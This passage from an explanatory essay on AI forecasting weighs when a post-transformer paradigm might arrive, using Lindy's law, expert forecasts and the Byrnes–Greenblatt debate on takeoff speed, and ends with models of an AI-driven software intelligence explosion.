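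The announcement was a false alarm about brain-like design, but the repeated correction was a real, if modest, advance. In October 2025 a researcher at Samsung removed the hierarchy, kept the repeated correction, and scored about 45% on the first set and 8% on the second with a network of just 7 million weights.

False alarms are a problem because real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose one in 200 announced paradigms is a genuine breakthrough, and a quick test passes 90% of the genuine ones and 10% of the others. A paradigm that passes has only about a 4% chance of being genuine. An expert who ignores every such announcement will nearly always be right, but will miss a genuine breakthrough when it comes.

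Newer systems raise the same questions. In August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* described BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway, whose developers see it as the start of a "post-transformer" era. They tested it on the original ARC puzzles from 2019 and said it cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. A low cost on one kind of puzzle could be an early sign of a major breakthrough, or it could equally come from a specialized system that does nothing else well. To tell the difference, testers would have to give an ordinary transformer the same training, then try the new design on larger tasks that are less like the puzzles.

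Checks like these are quick when the developers cooperate. Sapient had published its code, so the ARC Prize team found out what produced the scores in less than two months. Outsiders could not have done this with a secret system.

### What laboratories no longer publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, sources of training text and amount of compute. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. Such secrecy also makes progress harder to study. Gundlach and colleagues could not tell which rule many developers had used to balance data and network size, and they note that their list of inventions may omit some lesser-known ones.

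Secrecy can make a breakthrough hard to foresee because its date depends on what the best-informed team knows, while everyone else is judging from older information. As Yudkowsky puts it, progress depends on peak knowledge, not average knowledge. One reader of his essay replied that this is true but easy to exaggerate. If nobody outside a company has seen any sign of a breakthrough, that is at least weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

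AI companies are also bad at keeping secrets. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some people there thought might be a breakthrough. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, ten months later, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a method for training a comparable model. So the work leaked well before the release, and a competitor caught up within a few months. But in 2023 outsiders had no good way to tell the rumor about Q* from rumors that came to nothing.

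Byrnes worries more that the breakthrough will be overlooked than that it will be kept secret. He thinks the people most likely to find a new paradigm are working with toy models and posting their results online. In that case, the early papers may already be public, among thousands of others that look just as unimportant.

An AI company's silence would be a weak sign of a breakthrough, because the leading companies already keep quiet about ordinary improvements. Silence was more informative in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

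## Can the date be estimated all the same?

Forecasters who can't describe the next learning algorithm can still look at how often ideas of similar importance have appeared. Scott Alexander, who blogs about science and AI, tried this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who think LLMs can't reach human level without a new paradigm and conclude that human-level AI is too far off to worry about. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, then asks how long it should take to arrive.

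### Lindy's law

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about that long again. Suppose today is a random moment in the gap between the last big advance and the next one. The fraction of the gap that has already passed, $f$, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If $s$ years have passed, the whole gap lasts $s/f$ years. The next advance comes within $t$ years if $s/f\le s+t$, which means $f\ge s/(s+t)$. The chance of that is

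$$P=1-\frac{s}{s+t}=\frac{t}{s+t}$$

When Alexander wrote, the transformer was 9 years old. Modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was 16, since he dates it to 2010. The chance reaches 50% when $t$ equals $s$, so the median waits are 9 and 16 years. It reaches 25% when $t$ is a third of $s$, which is 3 years for an advance like the transformer and a little over 5 for one like deep learning. As Alexander points out, people who expect LLMs to reach human-level thinking without a breakthrough give about the same three to five years. Even someone who is sure that a big idea is missing should therefore take seriously the chance of human-level thinking within a few years.

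The result depends heavily on which past advance the missing idea resembles. The table applies the formula to the landmarks on Alexander's own list.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human judgments (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
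| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multilayer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

The exact dates matter less than this choice. One reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed dating deep learning from 2015, the year of the influential image-recognition network ResNet, instead of 2010. That would move the 25% mark for deep learning from about 5 years to about 4, while moving from the transformer row to the last row adds 17 years.

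Alexander has a reason to ignore the last row. The brain is a neural network, so he thinks human-level AI will very likely be one too, and will probably use deep learning. If he is right, the missing idea replaces something more recent than 1967. But a researcher who expects the brain's learning rule to differ completely from deep learning's could reasonably choose a lower row.

### A forecast that keeps moving

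Several readers objected that the rule's estimate depends on when someone applies it. In 2018, the rule would have predicted a new paradigm in about a year. Five minutes after the release of the first GPT model, it would have predicted one in five minutes. If no new paradigm arrives by 2033, the transformer row will have a median of 2049 instead of 2035.

Because new paradigms have no schedule, it can be reasonable to expect a longer remaining wait the longer we have already waited. One reader compares this to playing a video game in the hope that a defeated enemy will drop a rare item. If the player doesn't know how rare the item is, a long wait is evidence that it is very rare, so the estimate of the remaining wait should grow. With a bus that runs every 20 minutes, the passenger knows the schedule, so a long wait means the bus is probably close.

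The rule is also right on average, in a limited sense. During the 43 years between multilayer networks and modern deep learning, its median estimate was too early for the first half of the wait and too late for the second half. The same would happen with a gap of any length in any field, so the rule's good record isn't evidence about AI. The only fact about AI in the calculation is one date, and another reader objected that an estimate based on a single data point is close to made up.

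The rule also assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between advances, which probably isn't true. People started asking what would replace LLMs once LLMs had become impressive, several years after the transformer appeared. If people usually ask late in a gap, the next advance should come sooner than the rule suggests. But the rule gives a 10% chance that a successor to the transformer will take more than 81 years. Long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite, so the rule gives a median date but no expected date.

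A more serious weakness is that the rule leaves out everything else people know. When Byrnes wrote about the Riemann hypothesis in June 2025, it had been open for nearly 166 years. Under Lindy's law, the chance of a proof within the next 17 months was less than 1%, yet one arrived in that time. A single unlikely event doesn't refute a rule that gives such events a small probability. But mathematicians had acquired a powerful new tool, which was a clear reason to expect a shorter wait.

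### Harder ideas and more researchers

The readers also suggested assuming that big ideas arrive at a steady average rate. With an average gap of $m$ years, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is $1-e^{-t/m}$. Alexander's list has a gap of 43 years before deep learning and one of 7 years before the transformer, for an average of 25. That average gives a 33% chance within ten years, while the more recent gap alone gives 76%. The range is as wide as before because two gaps provide little more information than one date.

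The rate may also change. Researchers presumably find the easy ideas first, which would make each new paradigm harder to find than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers as they age, and that the two effects roughly cancel. The number of AI researchers has grown at a pace he considers unprecedented for a science, and AI systems may soon add to that number. He therefore expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law predicts and treats its estimates as an upper bound on the wait.

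He gives no measurements for the claim that the effects cancel, and another part of his essay weakens it. He argues that the leading labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, most of the new researchers are working on LLMs, and the number looking for a replacement may have grown much less. He expects a few months of confusion when LLMs stall, while the labs try proposals they already have. The date of a new paradigm would then depend largely on when LLMs stop improving, which isn't a factor in Lindy's law.

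Some smaller companies aren't waiting for that. A reader points out that they can't afford to compete on scale, so they have a reason to try unusual ideas now. Transformer reports that, besides Silver's company, LeCun's AMI and World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, have each raised $1 billion or more. That is a lot of money for research, but much less than the leading labs spend on LLMs.

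### What people in the field expect

In *Foom & Doom 1*, written in mid-2025, Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will take "probably 5 to 25 years", and adds that nobody knows. He argues against a longer wait by noting that AI went from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that much of that time went into building data centers and training experts, which a new paradigm could use at once. Deep learning itself was a neglected field as recently as 2012. His lower limit rests on his impression of how far researchers in the area have got, an informed judgment that outsiders can't check. For the upper limit, he points to hard problems that stayed unsolved for decades.

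A commenter on the essay starts from the low price of as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime. If human-level AI becomes possible at around that scale, people will first explore that scale thoroughly in the next ten years. On this argument, the commenter puts the chance of human-level AI within ten years at no more than about 25%, and later settles on about 20% if progress on LLMs fizzles out. The commenter also gives some weight to the possibility that the search will need nearly as much compute as evolution used. A figure well below 50% seems reasonable, because cheap compute makes experiments possible but someone still has to think of the right one.

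One commenter gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a paradigm shift or a burst of algorithmic progress will cause a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress. The chance rises to about 20% for the whole period before AI far surpasses people. The commenter also gives a 65% chance that LLMs will turn out to have been the key paradigm if human-level AI arrives before 2035. The commenter says this last estimate isn't very well considered and has trouble imagining going above 90% or below 30%.

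Demis Hassabis's estimate is harder to interpret. In an April interview, he gave even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of the interview, lists continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory as the unsolved problems. Meanwhile, his predicted dates have moved closer. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thought in April that human-level AI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three.

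Hassabis's statements are consistent only if he expects someone to find the missing ideas very quickly. Suppose "two to three years" means a 70% chance within three years, and that the chance is 90% if no new idea is needed. If a new idea is as likely to be needed as not, the chance must still be 50% when one is needed. Lindy's law gives only a 25% chance of finding a single idea as big as the transformer in that time. If two such ideas have to come one after the other, the steady-rate model gives a 42% chance of finding both within ten years if the gaps average 7 years, and 6% if they average 25. Hassabis may think the missing ideas are smaller than the transformer, or know of unpublished work that is nearly finished. He may also have become more confident since April that nothing big is missing. As the head of Google DeepMind, he has better information than almost anyone and a commercial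 interest in sounding optimistic.

Surveys give limited evidence about dates. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up present methods would be enough for human-level AI. A respondent who doubted this might expect the missing idea next year or in fifty years. Someone who expects LLMs to succeed with modest additions could also give the same answer as someone who thinks they are a dead end. The respondents answered before the mathematical results of 2026.

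### How recent forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and the future, and he made some of the forecasts himself. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who most underestimated AI. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

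| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

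Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, but he made two mistakes that he later corrected. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he misjudged how test scores rise. When scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

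Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, checked its numbers in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd also concedes that his forecast for AI revenue may turn out too high, and that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

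Everything in the table above had a curve that forecasters could extend. They had to judge how steep it was and whether it would continue, and Todd's corrections made him better at that. A new paradigm has no such curve before it arrives. One forecaster might think LLMs will reach human level in 2029, and another that they will stall in 2030 and a different method will succeed in 2045. Both could have predicted every result in the table perfectly, so we can't tell from the results which of them is right. No replacement for the transformer arrived in those eighteen months either, so Todd had no forecast of one to score.

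The forecasts are also correlated. Anyone who correctly guessed that the faster trend would continue did well on mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so four good results of that kind are closer to one lucky or skillful judgment than to four.

Mathematics is a partial exception, because some forecasters had to predict when AI would first achieve something, rather than when it would reach a certain score. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI solved one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. The early solution is a good reason to distrust experts who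 are sure that LLMs can't do something. It is weaker evidence about when people will find a new method, because the researchers mostly misjudged how far the existing one would go.

Evidence about that second skill consists mainly of stories. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis says that when DeepMind began working on predicting protein structures, most people thought accurate prediction was at least 10 or 20 years away. He also recalls that DeepMind's first game-playing program went for months without winning a single point at Pong, a simple video game. With money running out, he wondered whether the company was 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. A team whose method was never going to work could have had the same doubts after months of failure, but few people would interview its founder, so the published stories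 come mostly from teams that succeeded.

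## Once the idea exists, how fast could it reach human level?

Even after someone has the idea, turning it into a human-level system would take time. The transformer took more than five years to get from a translation paper to a popular chatbot. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects the next paradigm to get much further, reaching superintelligence within two years of a point when the new method still looks irrelevant. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

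### The work between an idea and a working system

Developers first have to get the idea to work at all, which takes little hardware. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever recalled that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, equivalent to about two of today's. This step takes time because each experiment depends on the result of the one before, so hiring more people doesn't speed it up much. A hundred experiments in a row take just over three months if each lasts a day, and nearly four years if each lasts two weeks.

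Next, developers tune the method by finding good settings and rewriting the software so that chips don't sit idle. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that software optimization can make a hastily written first version about 20 times more efficient. Perhaps another threefold gain remains after many months of such work. These gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

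Scaling up means training a larger network on more chips. Existing data centers have plenty of chips, but engineers would have to split an unfamiliar algorithm across thousands of them, and somebody would have to persuade a company to lend them out. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that the transformer didn't become famous immediately. Researchers built on it because it kept working as they trained it with more and more compute.

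The system also needs something to learn from. Text and video already exist, and simulations can run faster than real time, but events in a real job can't. If a change in prices takes three months to affect sales, faster chips won't shorten the wait, although a thousand copies could each try a different price. Sutskever compares a newly finished superintelligence to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet and has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

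After that, copying the trained system is quick, and the number of copies depends on how much computing power and memory each one needs. By the earlier estimates, one large data center could run from 150 to 150,000 minds at human speed.

### Why Byrnes expects so little work

Byrnes guesses that a new paradigm will need 0 to 30 person-years of research and development to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. Even 30 person-years is very little work. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, recently added six "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), who together with Silver could do that much in a little over four years.

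The 30 person-year estimate is less extreme than it sounds, because Byrnes leaves out the early work on a method, which could take decades. He calls a method impressive once it can help with AI research, open up huge new markets or at least seem visibly intelligent. Before that, he expects it to resemble today's probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty. Probabilistic programming has a few good benchmark results, a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters, but most people in AI ignore it.

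Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes early because a brain-like system would have to build its own understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with chess, whereas LLMs become useful quickly by imitating human text. Every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would also keep such a system from using language or doing intellectual work that LLMs can't do. So he expects that by the time it did anything impressive, its developers would have overcome nearly all the obstacles.

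Developers could then improve the system in fairly simple ways. Byrnes lists adding more neurons, running the system faster, making it more curious, and copying it and merging what the copies learn. A skeptic could answer that developers would use all these tricks earlier, to make up for a weak algorithm. Byrnes replies that something would then have to let the system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he doesn't see what that could be. If developers did get stuck, they could look for missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once people understood the brain's overall method. But failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially for a method nobody has seen.

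Byrnes also expects training to be quick, perhaps two weeks from a blank network to adult level. He assumes the system learns at least 100 times faster than a child. At 100 times, twenty years of growing up would take ten weeks, so finishing in two weeks would require a speedup of about 520. If a lifetime of learning takes $10^{24}$ FLOP, a two-week run would also require more than 800 H100s, a data-center chip from 2022, running at full speed. Byrnes has about ten in mind, because he thinks the brain's algorithm needs much less computation. A large company could easily supply 800, and two years would leave time for about fifty consecutive runs.

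None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Many people who expect a fast takeoff think AI will get much harder to improve (its "recalcitrance" will rise), but that AI systems will increase the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") even faster. Byrnes instead expects the new paradigm to be easy to improve. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years with no help from the AI. Self-improvement might shorten the end of that period, but he thinks an AI good enough at research to do that would already be about as good at everything else.

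### Where the millions of person-years come from

Byrnes contrasts his figure with the millions of person-years that he says *AI 2027* implies for the same gap. In that scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding AI in March 2027. Together they match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million person-years of coding each year. OpenBrain later runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which would be 3.75 million person-years annually if four copies still equal one top coder. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December, after roughly two million person-years of work.

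That total exaggerates how much work is necessary. The 50,000 sped-up coders make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, because they run into other bottlenecks and diminishing returns. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the scenario's background research, gives a more useful measure by estimating how long a fixed group of human researchers would need without help from AI or more compute for training.

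| From | To | Median time for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI that codes better than anyone | AI that does AI research as well as the best people | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| AI that does AI research as well as the best people | AI that is vastly better at it | 19 years |
| AI that is vastly better at AI research | AI that is vastly better at everything | 95 years |

The medians add up to 118 years. If the group has 1,000 researchers, that is 118,000 person-years, far less than two million but still almost 4,000 times Byrnes's upper figure. With AI doing most of the research, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the whole transition to take about a year. They warned that these numbers rely substantially on intuition, and their 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years. AI Futures (2025) has since replaced the model with one that puts full automation of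 coding about three to five years later than the original did.

Both estimates can be right, because one describes LLMs and the other describes a method that doesn't exist yet. LLMs could need a century of human research to reach superintelligence even if a better algorithm needed very little. The disagreement is over whether a new method would also need a lot of research.

### Would weaker versions come first?

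Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes, objecting that inefficient, partial versions would come first. He expects that more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, someone with a much larger cluster will train a weaker system that can still automate big parts of AI research.

He also proposed the hypothetical early system that needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime. Closing that gap would take 6.3 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, three years at tenfold, and a year and a half at a hundredfold. During that time, the system would be expensive but impressive, and outsiders could watch it improve.

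Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea would take little work to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet building today's LLMs took years of research. Besides combining the new method with an LLM, developers could use $10^{26}$ FLOP to train it to imitate the best human data. This would make an unfinished version useful sooner, and people would pay for it.

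Byrnes replies that imitation would probably make a brain-like learner worse. He imagines a smart person who hears something she doesn't understand. Normally she would try to find out what it meant, but a device in her brain that made her repeat the words whenever the same situation came up would hinder her understanding. He concludes that a hybrid would be no better than an LLM. His estimate covers only the work that remains after a method can do impressive things that LLMs can't. Greenblatt answers that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on a random collection of computer code makes them better at all kinds of other tasks.

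The history of computer Go gives some support to both Greenblatt and Byrnes. DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat that version 100 games to none. Imitation produced an impressive system sooner, as Greenblatt would expect, but the system that learned without it was stronger, as Byrnes would expect.

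Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. In 2014 the best programs could beat a professional only with a head start of about four stones, and two years later AlphaGo beat Lee. The paper that introduced AlphaGo had 20 authors. Even if they all worked on it full time for two years, that would be 40 person-years, not far above Byrnes's range. But Go is one game with exact rules that a computer can play millions of times.

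Greenblatt notes that computers took many years to pass through the range of human ability in both chess and Go. A single training run can pass through it much faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. He warns that progress within one run can be misleading and prefers to ask how much extra compute each gain in skill requires.

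He places a skilled Go player two standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. He estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to improve by those 5.5 standard deviations. For AI that matches top humans, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement would take $10^{5.5/1.2}$, or about 38,000, times more compute. If reaching the skilled level took $10^{24}$ FLOP, reaching the higher one would take about 75 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Better algorithms could reduce that, but finding them takes time. The 1.2 figure is a forecast, and a paradigm that learned very differently could improve much more with each tenfold increase in compute.

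Greenblatt also points out that the comparison with Go undermines the idea that a small team with a few chips could reach human level. If LLMs are like the older Go programs, they will do a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrives, and the new paradigm will then need a year or two and enormous computing power to overtake the best people.

Even if useful partial versions are possible, their developers may not release them. Byrnes thinks low computing costs would remove the pressure to earn revenue early. Engineers might do better to spend their time improving the current version than preparing it for customers. Investors will fund unusual research long before there is a product, as they have at Ineffable Intelligence. Greenblatt's argument is therefore strongest if the early versions need a huge cluster, because it is hard to keep such a project small or secret. If they run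 on ten chips, a company could develop several useful versions without showing any to outsiders.

### How much improvement would be left to find?

In February 2026, Byrnes connected this dispute to an older one. One side thinks people working on a machine learning problem very quickly get close to the best efficiency that their method, data and hardware allow. The other expects a very large number of further improvements, which take many thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

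Byrnes leans toward the view that people reach the limit quickly, and loosely associates it with Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano imagined giving 20 good graduate students from 1990 the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, but none of its AI research. He found it plausible that they could nearly match the best AI of 2017 in three years, or 60 person-years.

Christiano and Byrnes share the premise that algorithms quickly reach the limit set by data and hardware. Christiano expects gradual progress, since progress would then depend on how fast data and hardware grow, and that growth is usually steady. Byrnes gets a sudden takeoff from the same premise by adding that a new paradigm could raise the limit and that the hardware for it already exists.

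He thinks the history of LLMs supports this school, though he calls the analogy weak evidence and says he may be misreading that history. Not counting the transformer, he allows for a tenfold gain from core learning algorithms since 2018, or only about a third more efficiency each year. Thousands of researchers have worked on LLMs in that time, so the school that expects endless work is right about the amount of effort but overestimates how much it achieves.

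A public contest offers some evidence of how quickly such gains run out. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed score as fast as possible on eight H100s. The record fell from 45 minutes to about five by November, and to about three by January 2025. A commenter on Byrnes's post analyzed the records and found that early ones typically brought larger improvements than later ones. A few volunteers found a 15-fold gain in less than eight months, which suggests that a new method could improve very quickly at first. But some of that gain came from techniques that AI companies already used, and tuning a small model is much easier than tuning a large one.

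Another commenter gives a possible counterexample. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two families of models from 2023 used to reach the same score on a common-sense test. If DeepMind had better methods, other competent teams were still far from the limit two years later. Byrnes suspects that the difference came from the data instead, because Gopher's training data contained about 20 times more text from books.

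Overall, the record modestly supports the view that the core design of LLMs approached its limit quickly. But a method can be near its limit and still be far from human level. LLMs needed human feedback, practice on checkable problems and expensive expert data to gain many of their present abilities, and they still can't retain what they learn on the job. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to avoid much of this work, because it wouldn't depend on prepared training data and would need so little compute that researchers could test it quickly. He infers these advantages from his theory of the new paradigm, and the history of LLMs can't confirm them.

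### Five years from the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer paper appeared in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT almost five and a half years later, in November 2022. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a new paradigm would take less time, because most of that time went into scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, he writes, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

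He is right about the first three years. Training the largest model in the 2017 paper took about $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOP. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about $3.1\times10^{23}$, nearly 14,000 times as much. A company with today's data centers could make the same increase in days.

But almost two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and LLMs became useful in that period mostly for reasons other than greater size. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human judgments, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A new paradigm might need its own equivalent of that training, and spare chips would do little to provide it.

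But this delay may have been longer than necessary. Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI on human comparisons in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper. Nobody turned the combination into a popular chatbot for more than five years. Today many more people would try such combinations, and they would start with better tools. This history is a reasonable guide to the kinds of work a new paradigm would need, but the work would probably take less time.

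### Two worked timelines

The table adds up the steps under two sets of assumptions, starting when a new core idea works on toy problems. Both columns assume that each chip does $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at full speed and achieves 40% of that in practice. Human-level training takes $10^{24}$ FLOP in the left column, and $10^{27}$ at first and $10^{26}$ after tuning in the right.

| Step | Favorable assumptions | Unfavorable assumptions |
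|---|---|---|
| Make it work | 60 one-day experiments in a row: 2 months | 100 one-week experiments in a row: 23 months |
| Tune it | 20 three-day experiments in a row: 2 months | A tenfold gain in efficiency, at tenfold a year: 12 months |
| Scale it up | Three one-month runs on 1,000 chips: 3 months | One year to obtain and program 100,000 chips, then three one-month runs: 15 months |
| Give it experience | Text, video and simulations are enough: no extra time | Practice in real jobs: 24 months |
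| Run many copies | Adapt existing servers: 1 month | Buy and install suitable hardware: 12 months |
| Total | 8 months | 86 months, or about 7 years |

Ten people working on the faster project would put in about seven person-years, well within Byrnes's range. A team averaging 200 people on the slower project would put in about 1,400, nearly 50 times his upper figure. The slower team could shorten its project by two years, to a little over five, by ordering its hardware early.

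Some steps can delay the faster project more than others. Replacing its assumption about tuning, scaling or copying with the unfavorable one still gives a total of 20 months or less. The same change raises the total to 29 months for the first step and 32 months for experience. Byrnes's two-year limit therefore depends mostly on whether experiments are short and whether the system can learn enough without spending years in real jobs.

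He can partly avoid the second problem because he defines superintelligence as requiring the ability to learn a subject rather than knowledge of it. He imagines a superintelligence that knows nothing about cryptocurrency spending a day reading and experimenting, equivalent to months or years of human study, and becoming more expert than anyone else. That is plausible for subjects that people have written down or that a computer can simulate, but less so for medicine or management, where a system may have to wait to see how its decisions turn out.

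### Why strong LLMs would make the jump smaller

The size of the jump depends on how capable AI already is when the new method arrives. In the invented lab described earlier, the best score on 1,000 office tasks rises by 50 a year. Suppose a new method can eventually do 950 of them. If it reaches that level when the best LLM can do 450, the best score jumps by 500, or ten years of progress at the usual rate. If the best LLM can already do 850, the jump is only 100, or two years of progress.

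Alexander goes further and expects no jump at all. He thinks labs will adopt a new paradigm when LLMs stall, and that progress will most likely resume from there at the old rate. This is reasonable if the new method is only slightly better than LLMs when labs adopt it, but existing chips might let it improve much faster than LLMs did.

Stronger LLMs could also shorten the warning. Byrnes expects a new paradigm to attract little attention or money until it can do things that LLMs can't. Suppose the lab's new method gains 100 tasks a month, and outsiders ignore it until it passes the best LLM. If that LLM can do 450 tasks, outsiders would have five months' warning before the new method reaches 950, but only one month's if the LLM can do 850.

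Byrnes doubts that intermediate systems would make the transition gradual enough. He argues that even if AI went from today's level to superintelligence in three or five steps, at least one step would be enormous. If some measure of ability increased a millionfold overall, the largest of five steps would be at least $10^{6/5}$, or about 16-fold. With twenty steps, the largest could be only about twofold, so his conclusion depends on there being few steps.

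The jump would also be smaller only in abilities that LLMs already have, such as mathematics and programming. The same method could still bring a very large jump in the ability to learn from experience and retain what was learned.

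## Could AI systems find the new paradigm themselves?

Strong LLMs could make the jump smaller, and if they become good enough at AI research, one of them might also find the missing learning algorithm. The timing would then no longer depend on when a person thinks of it. People who expect this usually imagine a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and the better software does the next round of research faster.

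### A loop that speeds up or fades

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when such a loop would accelerate. They imagine AI systems doing all the research on AI software with a fixed number of chips. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

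Their toy model starts with one AI that writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the fading case, but only 1.5 times as many in the accelerating case.

| Round | AIs at work | Papers needed, fading case | Time | Papers needed, accelerating case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
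| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

The three rounds take 9.5 months in the fading case and about 4.6 in the accelerating one. Because each accelerating round lasts 75% as long as the one before, even an endless series would take only $2/(1-0.75)=8$ months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow the process eventually, but they see no good reason to think those limits lie just above human level.

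Outside the toy model, they count cumulative effort $E$, meaning all the research done so far. Software efficiency $S$ grows as $E^r$, where $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. On fixed chips, the AI workforce grows in proportion to $S$, so for some constant $c$

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=cE^{r}$$

and each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Fading progress can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in about ten months.

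Epoch AI estimated $r$ at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson adjust upward for improvements that these studies leave out, and guess that $r$ is around 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole. The image-recognition study measured research effort by counting people who published in the field, which is a crude proxy. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the whole debate rests on less reliable data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the data.

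### Limits from chips and data

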